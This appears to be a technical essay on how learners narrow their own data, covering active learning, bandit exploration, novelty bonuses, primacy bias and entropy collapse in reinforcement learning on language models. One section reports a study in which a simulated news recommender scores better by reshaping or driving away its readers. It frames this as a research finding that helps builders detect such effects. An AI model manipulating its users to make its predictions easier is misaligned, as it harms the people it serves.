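Active learning avoids this confirmation bias by asking people to label the examples the model is most uncertain about. It can still miss part of the pool. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) shows this with four groups of points along a line. The learner must choose a threshold and classify everything to its left as negative and everything to its right as positive.

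| Group, from left to right | Share of the pool | True label |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Negative |
| Second | 5% | Positive |
| Third | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
| Fourth | 45% | Positive |

The best threshold lies between the first and second groups. It misclassifies only the negative half of the third group, for an error of 2.5%.

The learner begins with a few random labels, which probably all come from the two large groups. It places its threshold roughly midway between them, inside the third group, and queries the label of the point nearest the threshold. That point is also in the third group, and so is every later query. The threshold settles in the middle of the third group, and the learner misclassifies the whole second group, for an error of 5%, however many labels it queries. It never queries the second group because it classifies those points as negative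 with high confidence.

A larger random starting sample is less likely to miss the second group. A sample of ten labeled examples misses it about 60% of the time, and a sample of 50 misses it about 8% of the time. However, a large pool may contain many small groups, and the more there are, the more likely the starting sample is to miss at least one.

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a method that avoids the problem by considering every classifier still plausible. After the first few labels, any threshold between the two large groups is plausible. These thresholds classify the second group differently, so the learner requests labels for it. When all plausible classifiers give a point the same label, the learner adds the point with that label, which keeps the training set in the same proportions as the pool.

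### Correcting the selection with weights

In *importance weighting*, another correction, the learner gives every example a known chance of selection and weights each selected example by the inverse of that chance. If an example has selection probability p and loss L, it contributes L/p with probability p and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore L, as if the learner had included every example.

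*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) builds an active-learning method on this correction and proves limits on the number of labels the method needs. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the correction can be exact because the learner sets the selection probabilities, so the bias of its sample is known.

In the four-group example, adding random queries may not be enough without weights. Suppose the learner makes 1,000 queries, 100 of them random and 900 spread evenly over the third group. On average, five queries fall in the second group and 905 in the third. Without weights, the best threshold makes about 452 mistakes on this training set and the bad threshold makes five, so the learner keeps the bad one. With weights, each of the two small groups counts as 50 examples. The best threshold then makes 25 weighted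 mistakes and the bad one makes 50, so the learner switches to the best one.

No weight can make up for an example that a deterministic rule never selects. Weighting can also make training unstable when the chance of selection is very small, because an example selected with probability 0.001 counts a thousand times when it does appear.

*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) discusses how pools further complicate these corrections, most of which researchers developed for examples that arrive in an endless stream. A learner choosing from a pool usually doesn't want to pick the same example twice, so the selection probabilities change after every pick. One earlier method allows repeat picks to simplify the calculation, but then has to retrain on duplicates.

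Correcting the bias isn't always worthwhile. Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, found that the bias can help when a large neural network trains on relatively few examples. Such a network fits its training data so closely that its training loss is too low, and selecting difficult examples can partly offset this. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* cites researchers who question the value of importance weighting in deep learning, and reports findings consistent with their doubts. Importance weights also matter less once a network fits every training example almost perfectly. They are probably more useful for simple models, or for estimating a model's error on the whole pool from a selected sample.

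### Errors that more data can't fix

A rule that targets errors can use most of its labeling budget on examples the model cannot learn from. Dasgupta and Hsu describe a pool with two equally large clusters, where the learner gives every point its cluster's majority label. The minority label belongs to 5% of the points in cluster A and 50% in cluster B. Their adaptive rule samples in proportion to possible error, so it takes ten times as many labels from B as from A, or about 91% of all labels.

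If B remains evenly mixed however finely the learner divides it, while dividing A would remove all of A's errors, random sampling does better. Dasgupta and Hsu point out that the damage to overall accuracy is limited, because such a pool has a high error rate under any rule. The total error is 27.5% before the learner divides A and 25% afterwards. A builder who watched only the total might not notice that the rule had missed everything the model could still learn. (Novelty bonuses can draw an exploring agent towards noise for a similar reason.)

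A rule that follows learning progress should ignore B, but it has to measure progress accurately. When accuracy is near 50%, a test of 400 questions has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The difference between two independent tests has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a topic that improves by two points a round can easily appear not to improve.

The problem gets worse with many topics. Among 100 topics of pure noise, the one that appears to improve most will typically show a gain of about nine points by chance. A rule that always picks the topic with the greatest measured progress would choose that noise over a topic with a real gain of two points. Averaging over several rounds reduces this risk but makes the rule slower to respond when a topic stops being useful.

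Selecting topics by learning progress also neglects those on which improvement comes late. If a model needs 5,000 examples of a new kind of proof before its error starts to fall, a trial of 100 examples will show no more progress than a trial on random coin tosses. The system therefore needs a separate rule that guarantees some practice on every topic. Selecting only for improvement can also miss topics the model is forgetting. Ranking topics by the size of the change in either direction brings these back.

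### When coverage overtakes easy examples

With a small training budget, narrow data may be the better choice. In *Useful to Whom?*, Liu, Yin and Han (2026) compared easy examples with even coverage on labelled photographs from 100 classes. They used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, to choose both sets. For the easy set, they kept the images that the network learned first in a short training run. For the coverage set, they chose images whose average features matched those of the whole class. They then trained either the same network or one with twice as many channels in each layer on these fixed sets.

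The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Images per class | Standard: easy | Standard: coverage | Standard: random | Wide: easy | Wide: coverage | Wide: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27.1 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 26.0 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| 65 | 33.7 | 35.2 | 30.4 | 31.4 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| 100 | 37.6 | 43.0 | 38.3 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 34.6 |

The set chosen for coverage began to outperform the set of easy examples at 57 images per class on the standard network and at 85 on the wide one. At 65 images per class, the coverage set was therefore better on the standard network but worse on the wide one. By 100 images per class, the easy set did no better than random selection on the standard network.

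The size of this shift depends on the setting. On the larger ImageNet-1k collection at normal resolution, varying the network's width fourfold moved the crossover by less than one image per class with one measure of easiness and by about seven with another. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, choosing for coverage worked best at every budget tested, and easy examples beat random ones by less than a point.

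The two measures of easiness also agreed on only about 17% of the images they selected. Rerunning one of them with a different random seed reproduced only 37–41% of its selection, so which images count as easy depends partly on chance.

Because Liu and colleagues kept the sets fixed, their experiment shows how narrow data harms a model when no feedback can narrow the data further. It also shows why a small pilot can mislead. At 40 images per class, choosing easy examples clearly gives higher accuracy on both convolutional networks, but a builder who followed the same rule at 100 images per class would lose accuracy on both.

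### Questions of intermediate difficulty

Training a language model on marked answers involves a similar choice among existing questions. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) looked for questions that the model sometimes gets right. They trained it with GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and a program marks each one right or wrong. The model learns from how each mark differs from the group's average, so it learns nothing when all the marks are the same.

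If the model's chance of a correct answer is p, all 16 answers in a group get the same mark with probability p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶. This is about 85% when p = 0.99 and 19% when p = 0.9, but only about 0.003% when p = 0.5. Very hard questions, where p is near 0, waste groups in the same way.

A small language model called the selector reads each question and predicts √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of the marks. For each pick, it scores eight questions drawn at random from the pool. The system takes the highest-scoring question 80% of the time and a random one of the eight otherwise. The selector keeps learning from the marks on recent questions, so its predictions can change as the main model improves.

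On a pool of more than three million mathematics problems, this method beat ordinary GRPO by 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points across five models. It also needed 28–64% fewer training steps to reach ordinary GRPO's final accuracy. On a smaller pool of about 50,000 problems, it again beat ordinary GRPO on all five models. But for the largest model, a method that used the model's past results on each problem scored higher, at 38.9% against 36.0%.

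A rival method that chose questions with a predicted p near 0.5 did worse than ordinary GRPO on four of the five models when they trained on the larger pool. A possible reason, according to Mahrooghi and colleagues, is that a predictor that can't distinguish questions the model always gets right from those it always gets wrong may predict 0.5 for both, even though neither kind produces any variation in the marks. Predicting the variation directly avoids this mistake.

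Random picks made less difference than might be expected. One model's accuracy was 44.3% with no random picks, 44.6% with 20%, and 42.4% with 50%. The first two are too close to tell apart, given the variation between repeat runs. This may be partly because drawing eight random candidates already limits the selector. Even so, if the system always took the best of eight, a question ranked in the middle of the pool would have only about 6% of the chance it would have under purely random selection. With 20% random picks, that rises to 25%, and the lowest-ranked question keeps 20%.

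The method doesn't track learning progress, so a question that the model keeps getting right half the time stays at the top of the ranking even if the model isn't improving on it. Mahrooghi and colleagues tested accuracy on 5,000 problems drawn at random from each dataset. This test would probably reveal a severe loss of coverage, but they didn't report whether the selected topics became less varied. A model that writes its own problems must also keep the pool itself varied.

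### Small gains over random selection

The language-model agent in *AutoData*, which had to choose about 2.6% of a collection of 553 million web documents, also used random picks in the best selection programs it wrote. Its best program for text prediction filled a third of the selection at random, so every document kept at least a third of the chance it would have had under purely random selection. Its best program for a set of 22 benchmark tasks filled half at random.

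The agents also rarely wrote programs that simply took the highest-scoring documents. Of 200 programs written with GPT-5.5, 91% compared small groups of documents after adding random noise to their scores. Of those written with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, 87.5% set quotas for different parts of the collection. Both approaches spread the selection more widely than a single ranking would.

With a model of 125 million parameters, the first program did only slightly better than random selection, reducing the error from 0.9484 to 0.9475 bits per byte of text, or about 0.1%. At 1.3 billion parameters, random selection did slightly better, with an error of 0.7055 against 0.7065. Selecting text of middling perplexity was worse than random selection at all five model sizes. The collection had already been carefully filtered, which left less for any rule to improve. The test text also came from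 the same collection, which gave an advantage to rules that preserve the collection's original mix.

An audit of a much smaller system shows that such comparisons can mislead. In *FAER*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took 256 solutions that a language model had written to school mathematics problems and tried three rules for choosing 32 of them for further training. The first chose uniformly at random, the second favoured correctly formatted solutions, and the third combined several signals, including the model's confidence. Average accuracy after training was 77.9%, 76.8% and 79.6% respectively, compared with 80.1% before training. The 95% confidence interval for each difference from that baseline included zero.

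The combined rule scored highest of the three, but none of them improved the model, which a comparison of the rules alone would not have shown. Hu and colleagues also planned to train on reference solutions, to check that the training setup could produce an improvement, but never ran that test. They therefore can't say whether the solutions, the selection rules or the training method caused the failure. In a separate check on 512 problems, a better program for reading the final answers raised measured accuracy by 8.4 points on the same model outputs, more than the largest difference between the selection rules, which was 2.7 points.

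## Exploration: when early choices decide what is ever observed

Once a learner stops trying an option, it gets no more data about it, so underestimates last longer than overestimates. If the learner overrates an option, it keeps choosing it and the results bring the estimate down, but if it underrates the option, it stops choosing it and the estimate stays too low.

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between a risky option, which gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and a safe option, which always gives 0. The risky option is better because its expected reward is 0.2. The learner starts with the risky option and switches permanently to the safe one as soon as the average reward it has received so far is negative.

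That happens when losses first outnumber wins by one. Let h be the probability that this ever happens. Either the learner loses on the first try, with probability 0.4, or it wins and its total must then fall by two, one step at a time, with probability h for each step. So h = 0.4 + 0.6h², whose solutions are 1 and 0.4/0.6. The smaller solution applies because wins are more common than losses, so the total can rise and never come back. The learner therefore abandons the better option about 67% of the time, including 40% of the time after a single try and 54% within five tries.

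If the option won only 40% of the time, every learner would eventually abandon it, after five tries on average. Learners therefore always correct an overestimate, but two thirds of them never correct their underestimate of the good option. The good option's true value is 0.2, but learners' final estimates of it average about −0.38.

Requiring the learner to try the good option a minimum number of times before switching makes it less likely to abandon that option. It does so 41% of the time with ten compulsory tries and 12% with 50.

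Researchers call this kind of choice a *bandit problem*, after slot machines, and call the options *arms*. A *greedy* learner always takes the arm with the best average so far. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes the classic failure of this approach. Each arm gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the learner starts by trying each once. If the better arm gives 0 and the worse one gives 1, the learner never tries the better arm again. In *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved that such failures remain likely enough to matter even when the learner starts with many samples of each arm.

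*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows how a greedy learner can get stuck on a "decoy" arm even when it knows how the arms are related. Misleading early samples make the other arms look worse than the decoy, so the learner samples only the decoy from then on. Its estimate of the decoy is accurate, so nothing it observes reveals its mistake about the other arms.

Greedy choice can work when circumstances vary enough. Banihashem and colleagues cite proofs of this for systems with a wide variety of users, who lead the system to try different options. These proofs rely on strong assumptions, including a simple relationship between users' characteristics and rewards.

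### Why the recorded data underestimate options

Denrell and March (2001) called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They showed that learning by repeating successful actions produces a bias against risky and new alternatives, so an organisation can appear afraid of risk when it is only repeating what has worked.

The bias can arise even when the learner doesn't abandon an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example with normally distributed payoffs that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. A low early average therefore persists more than a high one, because fewer new samples offset it. The expected final average is −0.141, and the final average is negative 58.7% of the time.

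A learner that weighs its evidence by Bayes' rule avoids part of this problem. Denrell proves that such learners' beliefs are right on average, but that most of these learners still underestimate the option if they sample more after a good start. Fewer but larger overestimates balance the underestimates.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result about later analysis of the data. Suppose two options each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a greedy learner tries each once, then tries the leader again. The average payoff recorded for each option has an expected value of 0.4375 instead of 0.5. The theorem applies to any rule under which better results from an option never make it less likely to be chosen, provided that those results don't affect the choice among the other options.

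Standard exploration methods meet these conditions, so they don't remove the bias from the averages, though they do reduce it. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the bias in the best option's average soon disappeared under a method that explored, but levelled off under greedy choice. A team that uses a system's logs to decide which options to drop should therefore reserve some trials to assign independently of earlier results.

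### When giving up is the best policy

Even a well-designed learner can abandon the better option. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who doesn't know how well a product will sell at each of several prices. Even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never find out which price is best. Economists call this *incomplete learning*.

Even a learner following its best policy can abandon a good option, because exploring means giving up payoffs now for a chance of better ones later. Suppose the learner in the first example knows that the option is equally likely to win 60% or 40% of the time, and values a payoff 10% less for every round it has to wait. Its best policy is to quit when losses outnumber wins by two, so it abandons a good option (2/3)², or 44%, of the time. If it discounts later payoffs by only 1% a round, it should wait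 until losses outnumber wins by six, which lowers the chance of abandoning a good option to 9%.

The chance stays above zero at any fixed discount rate. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) stresses that Rothschild's result depends on discounting, and cites a proof that the corresponding rule without discounting learns completely.

*Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) explains why such a learner never returns. If the learner chooses based only on its current beliefs, then once it picks an arm with a known fixed payoff, it learns nothing new. Its beliefs stay the same, so it keeps choosing that arm.

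### What guaranteed exploration costs

The simplest way to keep every option in the data is to make some choices at random. Suppose the learner in the first example chooses at random in 10% of rounds, picking each option half the time, and otherwise takes the option with the better average. After abandoning the good option, the learner still tries it about once every 20 rounds. It needs five more tries on average to bring that option's total back to zero, so it returns to it after about 100 rounds. It may abandon the option again, but its estimate of the option's average approaches 0.2 in the long run.

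The learner that explores then earns 0.19 per round, losing 0.01 to random picks of the alternative. A learner that never explores earns 0.067 on average, because two thirds of such learners end up earning nothing. Exploration does little harm here because a bad choice has minor consequences. But a robot that makes ten decisions a second and takes 10% of them at random makes 3,600 random movements an hour, and some of these could damage it.

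Denrell and March point out that anything that protects a learner from rejecting good options too early also makes it persist longer with bad ones. If an option wins only 40% of the time, a learner that can quit at once loses 1 in total, while a learner that must try it 50 times loses about 10.

Exploration can be more selective. An *optimistic* method adds a margin to each option's average and shrinks it as that option is tried more, so a rarely tried option gets another chance. Banihashem and colleagues showed that the margin also has to grow slowly with the total number of rounds. With a fixed level of optimism, the method can still get stuck, so the expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas with the best methods it grows only with the logarithm of that number. They also found that when many people learn from one another's results, even a small share of optimists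 can prevent much of the loss.

Random choices work poorly when a reward depends on a long sequence of actions. If an agent must make 20 correct moves in a row, with two possible moves each time, random behaviour succeeds about once in a million attempts.

### Novelty bonuses and the noisy television

A *novelty bonus* can encourage longer exploration by giving the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus might be 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has seen a situation, or it might be the agent's error in predicting what it sees next. Either bonus shrinks as a situation becomes familiar, so the agent moves on. Because the bonus is part of the reward, the agent can also learn to plan a route towards situations it hasn't seen.

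The method fails when a source of novelty never runs out. Suppose an agent in a building finds a television that shows one of a million pictures at random whenever it presses a button. Nearly every press produces a new picture, so the agent earns a total bonus of almost 1,000 from 1,000 presses, compared with about 62 from 1,000 visits to the same corridor. It can earn a larger bonus by staying in front of the television than by exploring the rest of the building. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*. It also affects a bonus based on prediction error, because practice doesn't make a random picture predictable.

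The television also makes the number of distinct images a misleading measure of variety. That number keeps growing as the agent collects pictures from the screen, even though no new rooms are being added to its data. A builder should therefore count rooms as well as distinct images.

In principle, an agent rewarded for learning progress avoids the television. Another remedy is to train several prediction models on the same data and reward the agent where their predictions differ. With enough pictures from the television, the models should all converge on the same average prediction, but their predictions can still differ in a corridor the agent has barely seen. The bonus depends on the models being different enough from one another and having enough data from the television to converge.

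### Language models that choose too early

Language models can get stuck in the same way when they make a series of decisions, even without retraining between them. Their input includes the record of earlier choices and results, so each choice affects the information they have for the next one.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a language-model agent delegated a task to one of two other agents, one better than the other, in each of 50 rounds, over 30 runs. In most runs, the model settled within a few rounds on one agent, often the worse one, and kept choosing it. An optimistic bandit method chose the better agent most of the time but still tried the other occasionally.

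*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that Gemma 2 models, released in 2024, tried only about a quarter of ten available actions when they didn't write out their reasoning first. They also stopped trying new actions after about ten steps. Newer models may explore more, but training a model to make better decisions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models on 300-round bandit problems and counted how often they permanently stopped choosing the best arm. The trained models did this more often than the original model. This may be related to the way reinforcement learning can make a language model's answers less varied.

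### Learning one skill at a time

A learner that acts can also neglect a skill because its early attempts produce little useful feedback. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Ray Interference*, using a small problem with two situations and two actions. In each situation, the correct action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0.

Let J be the probability that the model chooses correctly in a given situation. If the model learns from its own actions, it gets a useful signal only when it chooses correctly, so the average signal strength is proportional to J(1 − J). If a teacher always supplies the correct action, the strength is proportional to 1 − J. When J is 0.01, the signal from the model's own actions is therefore a hundredth as strong as the teacher's.

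The two situations also share a parameter that makes one of the actions more likely in both. Training on one situation pushes this parameter in the wrong direction for the other. If uₖ = Jₖ(1 − Jₖ) for situation k, the rates of improvement are

dJ₁/dt = 2u₁² − u₁u₂ and dJ₂/dt = 2u₂² − u₁u₂.

When J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.3, these rates are −0.0027 and 0.0693. The model gets worse at the first situation while it learns the second, and starts to recover only when it has nearly mastered the second and that situation's signal fades. By then the first situation's signal is very weak, so total progress almost stops for a while. Schaul and colleagues call the combination *ray interference*.

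In the calculations, more than half of the models that started with low scores in both situations began in a region where one skill improved at the expense of the other. In 20% of simulated runs, the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or less for a period. With eight situations, the model typically learned the later ones separately, and each delay was much longer than the last.

The delays disappeared when each situation had its own parameters, when a teacher supplied the answers, or when the model practised with purely random actions. Even with only 10% random actions, the model tries the correct action at least 5% of the time, so the signal can't vanish. In this problem, an early lead in one skill only delays the other, and the model eventually learns both. But a project with a limited training budget may stop before that happens.

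Schaul and colleagues suggested that ray interference might explain pauses in learning on some Atari games, but didn't test this. They also noted that many deep reinforcement-learning systems show no such pauses. A builder can check for the problem by tracking each skill separately and seeing whether some stall while others improve. Choosing tasks by recent learning progress could make the problem worse, because it gives the leading skill even more practice.

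### Learning from another agent's data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a learner can do worse with data another agent collected than with data it collects itself. They trained pairs of agents to play Atari games. The active agent played and learned in the usual way. The passive agent had the same design but different random starting parameters, and it trained on the same batches of the active agent's data in the same order.

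Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active agent. Since both agents trained on identical data, a lack of variety in the data can't by itself explain the difference. The agents tended to agree on the value of actions the active agent usually took, but often disagreed on the value of other actions. After 100 million steps, their preferred actions differed in more than 75% of situations on average.

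A likely explanation is that the passive agent overrated actions that were rare in the data. An active agent that overrates an action tries it, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate. The passive agent never tries the action during training, so even its overestimates can persist. An agent's most useful data include the results of its own mistakes, which another agent with different mistakes won't collect.

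Ostrovski and colleagues then removed the difference in starting parameters. They trained one agent, copied it, and stopped the original from learning while it continued to play. The copy trained on the original's new data. Although the copy started with the same ability, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

The gap between the two agents shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. The passive agent also caught up more when the active agent took more random actions, because these produced data about a wider range of actions. But the random actions made the active agent play worse in games that need precise control, which is another drawback of guaranteed exploration.

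These findings show that anchoring to outside data has limits for an agent that acts. A fixed dataset keeps old situations in the training distribution, but it may not cover the mistakes the current agent would make. A reasonable starting point for a test is 10–20%, but other systems may need a different amount, because most of the detailed experiments used only four games and one family of algorithms.

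### When good data no longer help

An agent's early data can do lasting harm even if its later data are good. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They updated the agent 100,000 times on its first 100 data points alone, then continued training as usual. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million further steps of experience.

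That is far more repetition than any practical system would use, but an agent that made only nine updates per step also performed poorly. When Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a newly initialized agent with the same settings, the new agent improved rapidly. The first agent had therefore collected good enough data but could no longer learn from it. The researchers call this tendency to overfit early experience *primacy bias*.

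As a remedy, they reset some or all of the agent's parameters at regular intervals while keeping its stored experience. They tested this on three algorithms and averaged the middle half of the scores, which limits the influence of unusually good or bad runs.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | Simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
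| DrQ | Simulated robots, from images | 569 | 762 |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two. Resets caused brief drops in performance, which could be unacceptable in a system already in use. Also deleting the stored experience made the results much worse, because little data was then left to train the new parameters.

Nikishin and colleagues examined the experience of an agent that had made no progress on a task with rare rewards. The agent had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts, so it already had the experience it needed to learn from, and more exploration would not have addressed the main problem.

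A builder can use the same test to decide what to fix. If a fresh copy of the agent succeeds with the old data, the old parameters are probably the problem. The fresh copy should also be free to act and add its own experience, as in this experiment, because a passive learner may fail even when the data are good.

### Changing the inputs as a side effect or as an aim

In the bandit examples, the learner narrows its data, and so loses information, only as a side effect of pursuing rewards. But a system can also score better by making its future inputs easier, and some training methods select for this behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this difference in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is any change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. A news recommender, for example, could predict clicks more accurately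 by learning more about its readers, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

Krueger and colleagues built small tests in which changing the inputs improved later scores but worsened the current one. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its immediate reward by 0.5 but lowered its next reward by 1. The training method counted only the immediate reward, so the agent should have learned to defect.

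With ordinary training, it did. Adding *population-based training*, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, often changed the result. Copies that happened to cooperate had higher rewards in later rounds, so this process kept them, even though each copy's training rewarded only immediate gains. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more common.

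Cooperation also emerged without selection among copies. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, a single agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Rewards were higher after the agent cooperated, and because it usually repeated its previous choice, it tended to be cooperating again when it received them. Q-learning could therefore credit the current choice with a benefit that came from the previous one.

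Krueger and colleagues also tried *context swapping*, which moves each copy to a different environment after every step so that another copy benefits from its earlier actions. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in most cases. But with ten copies and replacement after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

They then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw used the service more. The readership therefore changed under any training method, and after a few hundred steps it typically consisted of a single type of reader. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership and readers' interests faster. Once accuracy passed 60%, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training did at the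 same accuracy. Context swapping didn't work well here.

The simulation shows that a builder has to examine how the project selects models, as well as the reward each model trains on. If a team trains a recommender to predict the next click but keeps whichever version has the best accuracy after a month, it can favour a version that has made its readers more predictable. Testing every version on the same group of readers, whom none of the versions has influenced, would remove that advantage. The simulation doesn't show how strongly real recommenders change their readers, since Krueger and colleagues built those effects into it.

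## Reinforcement learning on a language model's own answers

Like a bandit learner, a language model trained on scores for its own answers gets feedback only on the answers it writes. If a mathematics question has several good solution methods, the model's current tendencies determine which ones it tries, and therefore which ones training can reinforce.

In GRPO, the training method used in *Goldilocks RL*, the model writes a group of answers to one question, often eight, and learns by comparing their rewards. An answer's reward is usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability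 of every token in the right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, and the updated model writes the next group.

A method that appears in none of the answers gets no direct credit. Its probability can still change, because probabilities must add up to 1 and many methods share the same parameters, but the change doesn't depend on whether the method works. If the model uses a method with probability p, the probability that it appears in none of a group of eight answers is (1 − p)⁸.

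| How often the model uses the method | Missing from a group of 8 | Missing from a group of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 3% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% |

Returning to the same question only slowly raises the chance of sampling a rare method. After ten groups of eight answers, a method with a 1% share still has a 45% chance of never having appeared, even if its share stays at 1%.

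### Why a common method pulls ahead of an equally good one

A rare method can lose ground even if the model samples it in exact proportion to its share. Suppose a model answers a question with a common correct method 50% of the time, a rare correct method 5% of the time, and a wrong method otherwise. In a simplified model, each method has its own adjustable score, called a *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show that for this kind of model the average update to a method's logit is

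η × π × A,

where η is the learning rate, π is the method's current probability and A is its advantage. The two correct methods have the same advantage, but the model uses the rare one a tenth as often, so its logit rises a tenth as fast.

Under these updates, the common method's share is about 92.5% at 95% accuracy, and the rare method's share has halved to 2.5%. At 99% accuracy, the rare method's share is down to 1.2%. Under the replicator equation, which keeps equally good options in their original ratio, the rare method's share would have risen to 8.6% at 95% accuracy. Both methods earn the same reward, so the common method gained only because the model already used it more.

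### Entropy and pass@k

*Entropy* measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is the sum of −p ln p over all the options, so it is zero when one option has all the probability and about 1.39 when four options are equally likely. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 4 for four equally likely options and about 1.2 when one has 97% of the probability and the other three have 1% each. Papers on reinforcement learning usually report the entropy of the model's choice of next token, averaged over its answers.

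Cui and colleagues derive how entropy changes in one update of the simplified model:

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(ln π, π × A).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the answers the model already favours tend to have the larger updates. Rewarding a common answer therefore lowers entropy, and rewarding a rare one raises it. A model that chooses between two methods 90:10 has an entropy of 0.33. A shift to 95:5 reduces this to 0.20, while a shift to 80:20 increases it to 0.50. In a training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance stayed positive throughout and entropy kept falling. The covariance was larger on easier questions, so training on easy questions probably narrows a model's answers faster.

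*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k answers to a question is right, averaged over the questions in a test. If each answer to a question is right with probability p, pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, pass@k depends mostly on how many questions the model can solve at all.

The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has 60 questions that a model gets right 40% of the time and 40 questions that it gets right 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 80% but cuts the second to 0.1%.

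| | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 65% | 99.8% |
| After training | 48% | 60% | 69% |

The model is almost twice as good when asked each question once, but much worse when it generates 256 answers and a program picks out a correct one. This loss also matters for further training, because reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reinforce on a question that the model almost never solves.

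### The dispute over the limits of the base model

Researchers began to dispute whether this happens in practice in 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used *base models*, which are language models that have had only their first, general training. These were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They compared these with published versions that other teams had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. They also tested programming and questions about images, using starting models that had already had some fine-tuning.

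The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the starting models overtook them on every test as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In a model that Yue and colleagues trained themselves, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results.

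Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k for mathematics, because the program checks only the final answer. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions each model had solved. On one school mathematics test, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The results followed the same pattern for programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

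Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve but don't teach it new ways of reasoning. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves. Pass@k can't distinguish an impossible solution from a very rare one. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 1%. If training raises a solution's probability from one in a million to one in two, the model has a new ability for practical purposes, even though the base model could technically have produced that solution.

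Cui and colleagues gave a different account of the ceiling. They trained 11 base models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance. For each model, performance R and entropy H closely followed

R = −a e^H + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. Performance therefore rises as the effective number of tokens falls, and when entropy reaches zero it can rise no further than b − a. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

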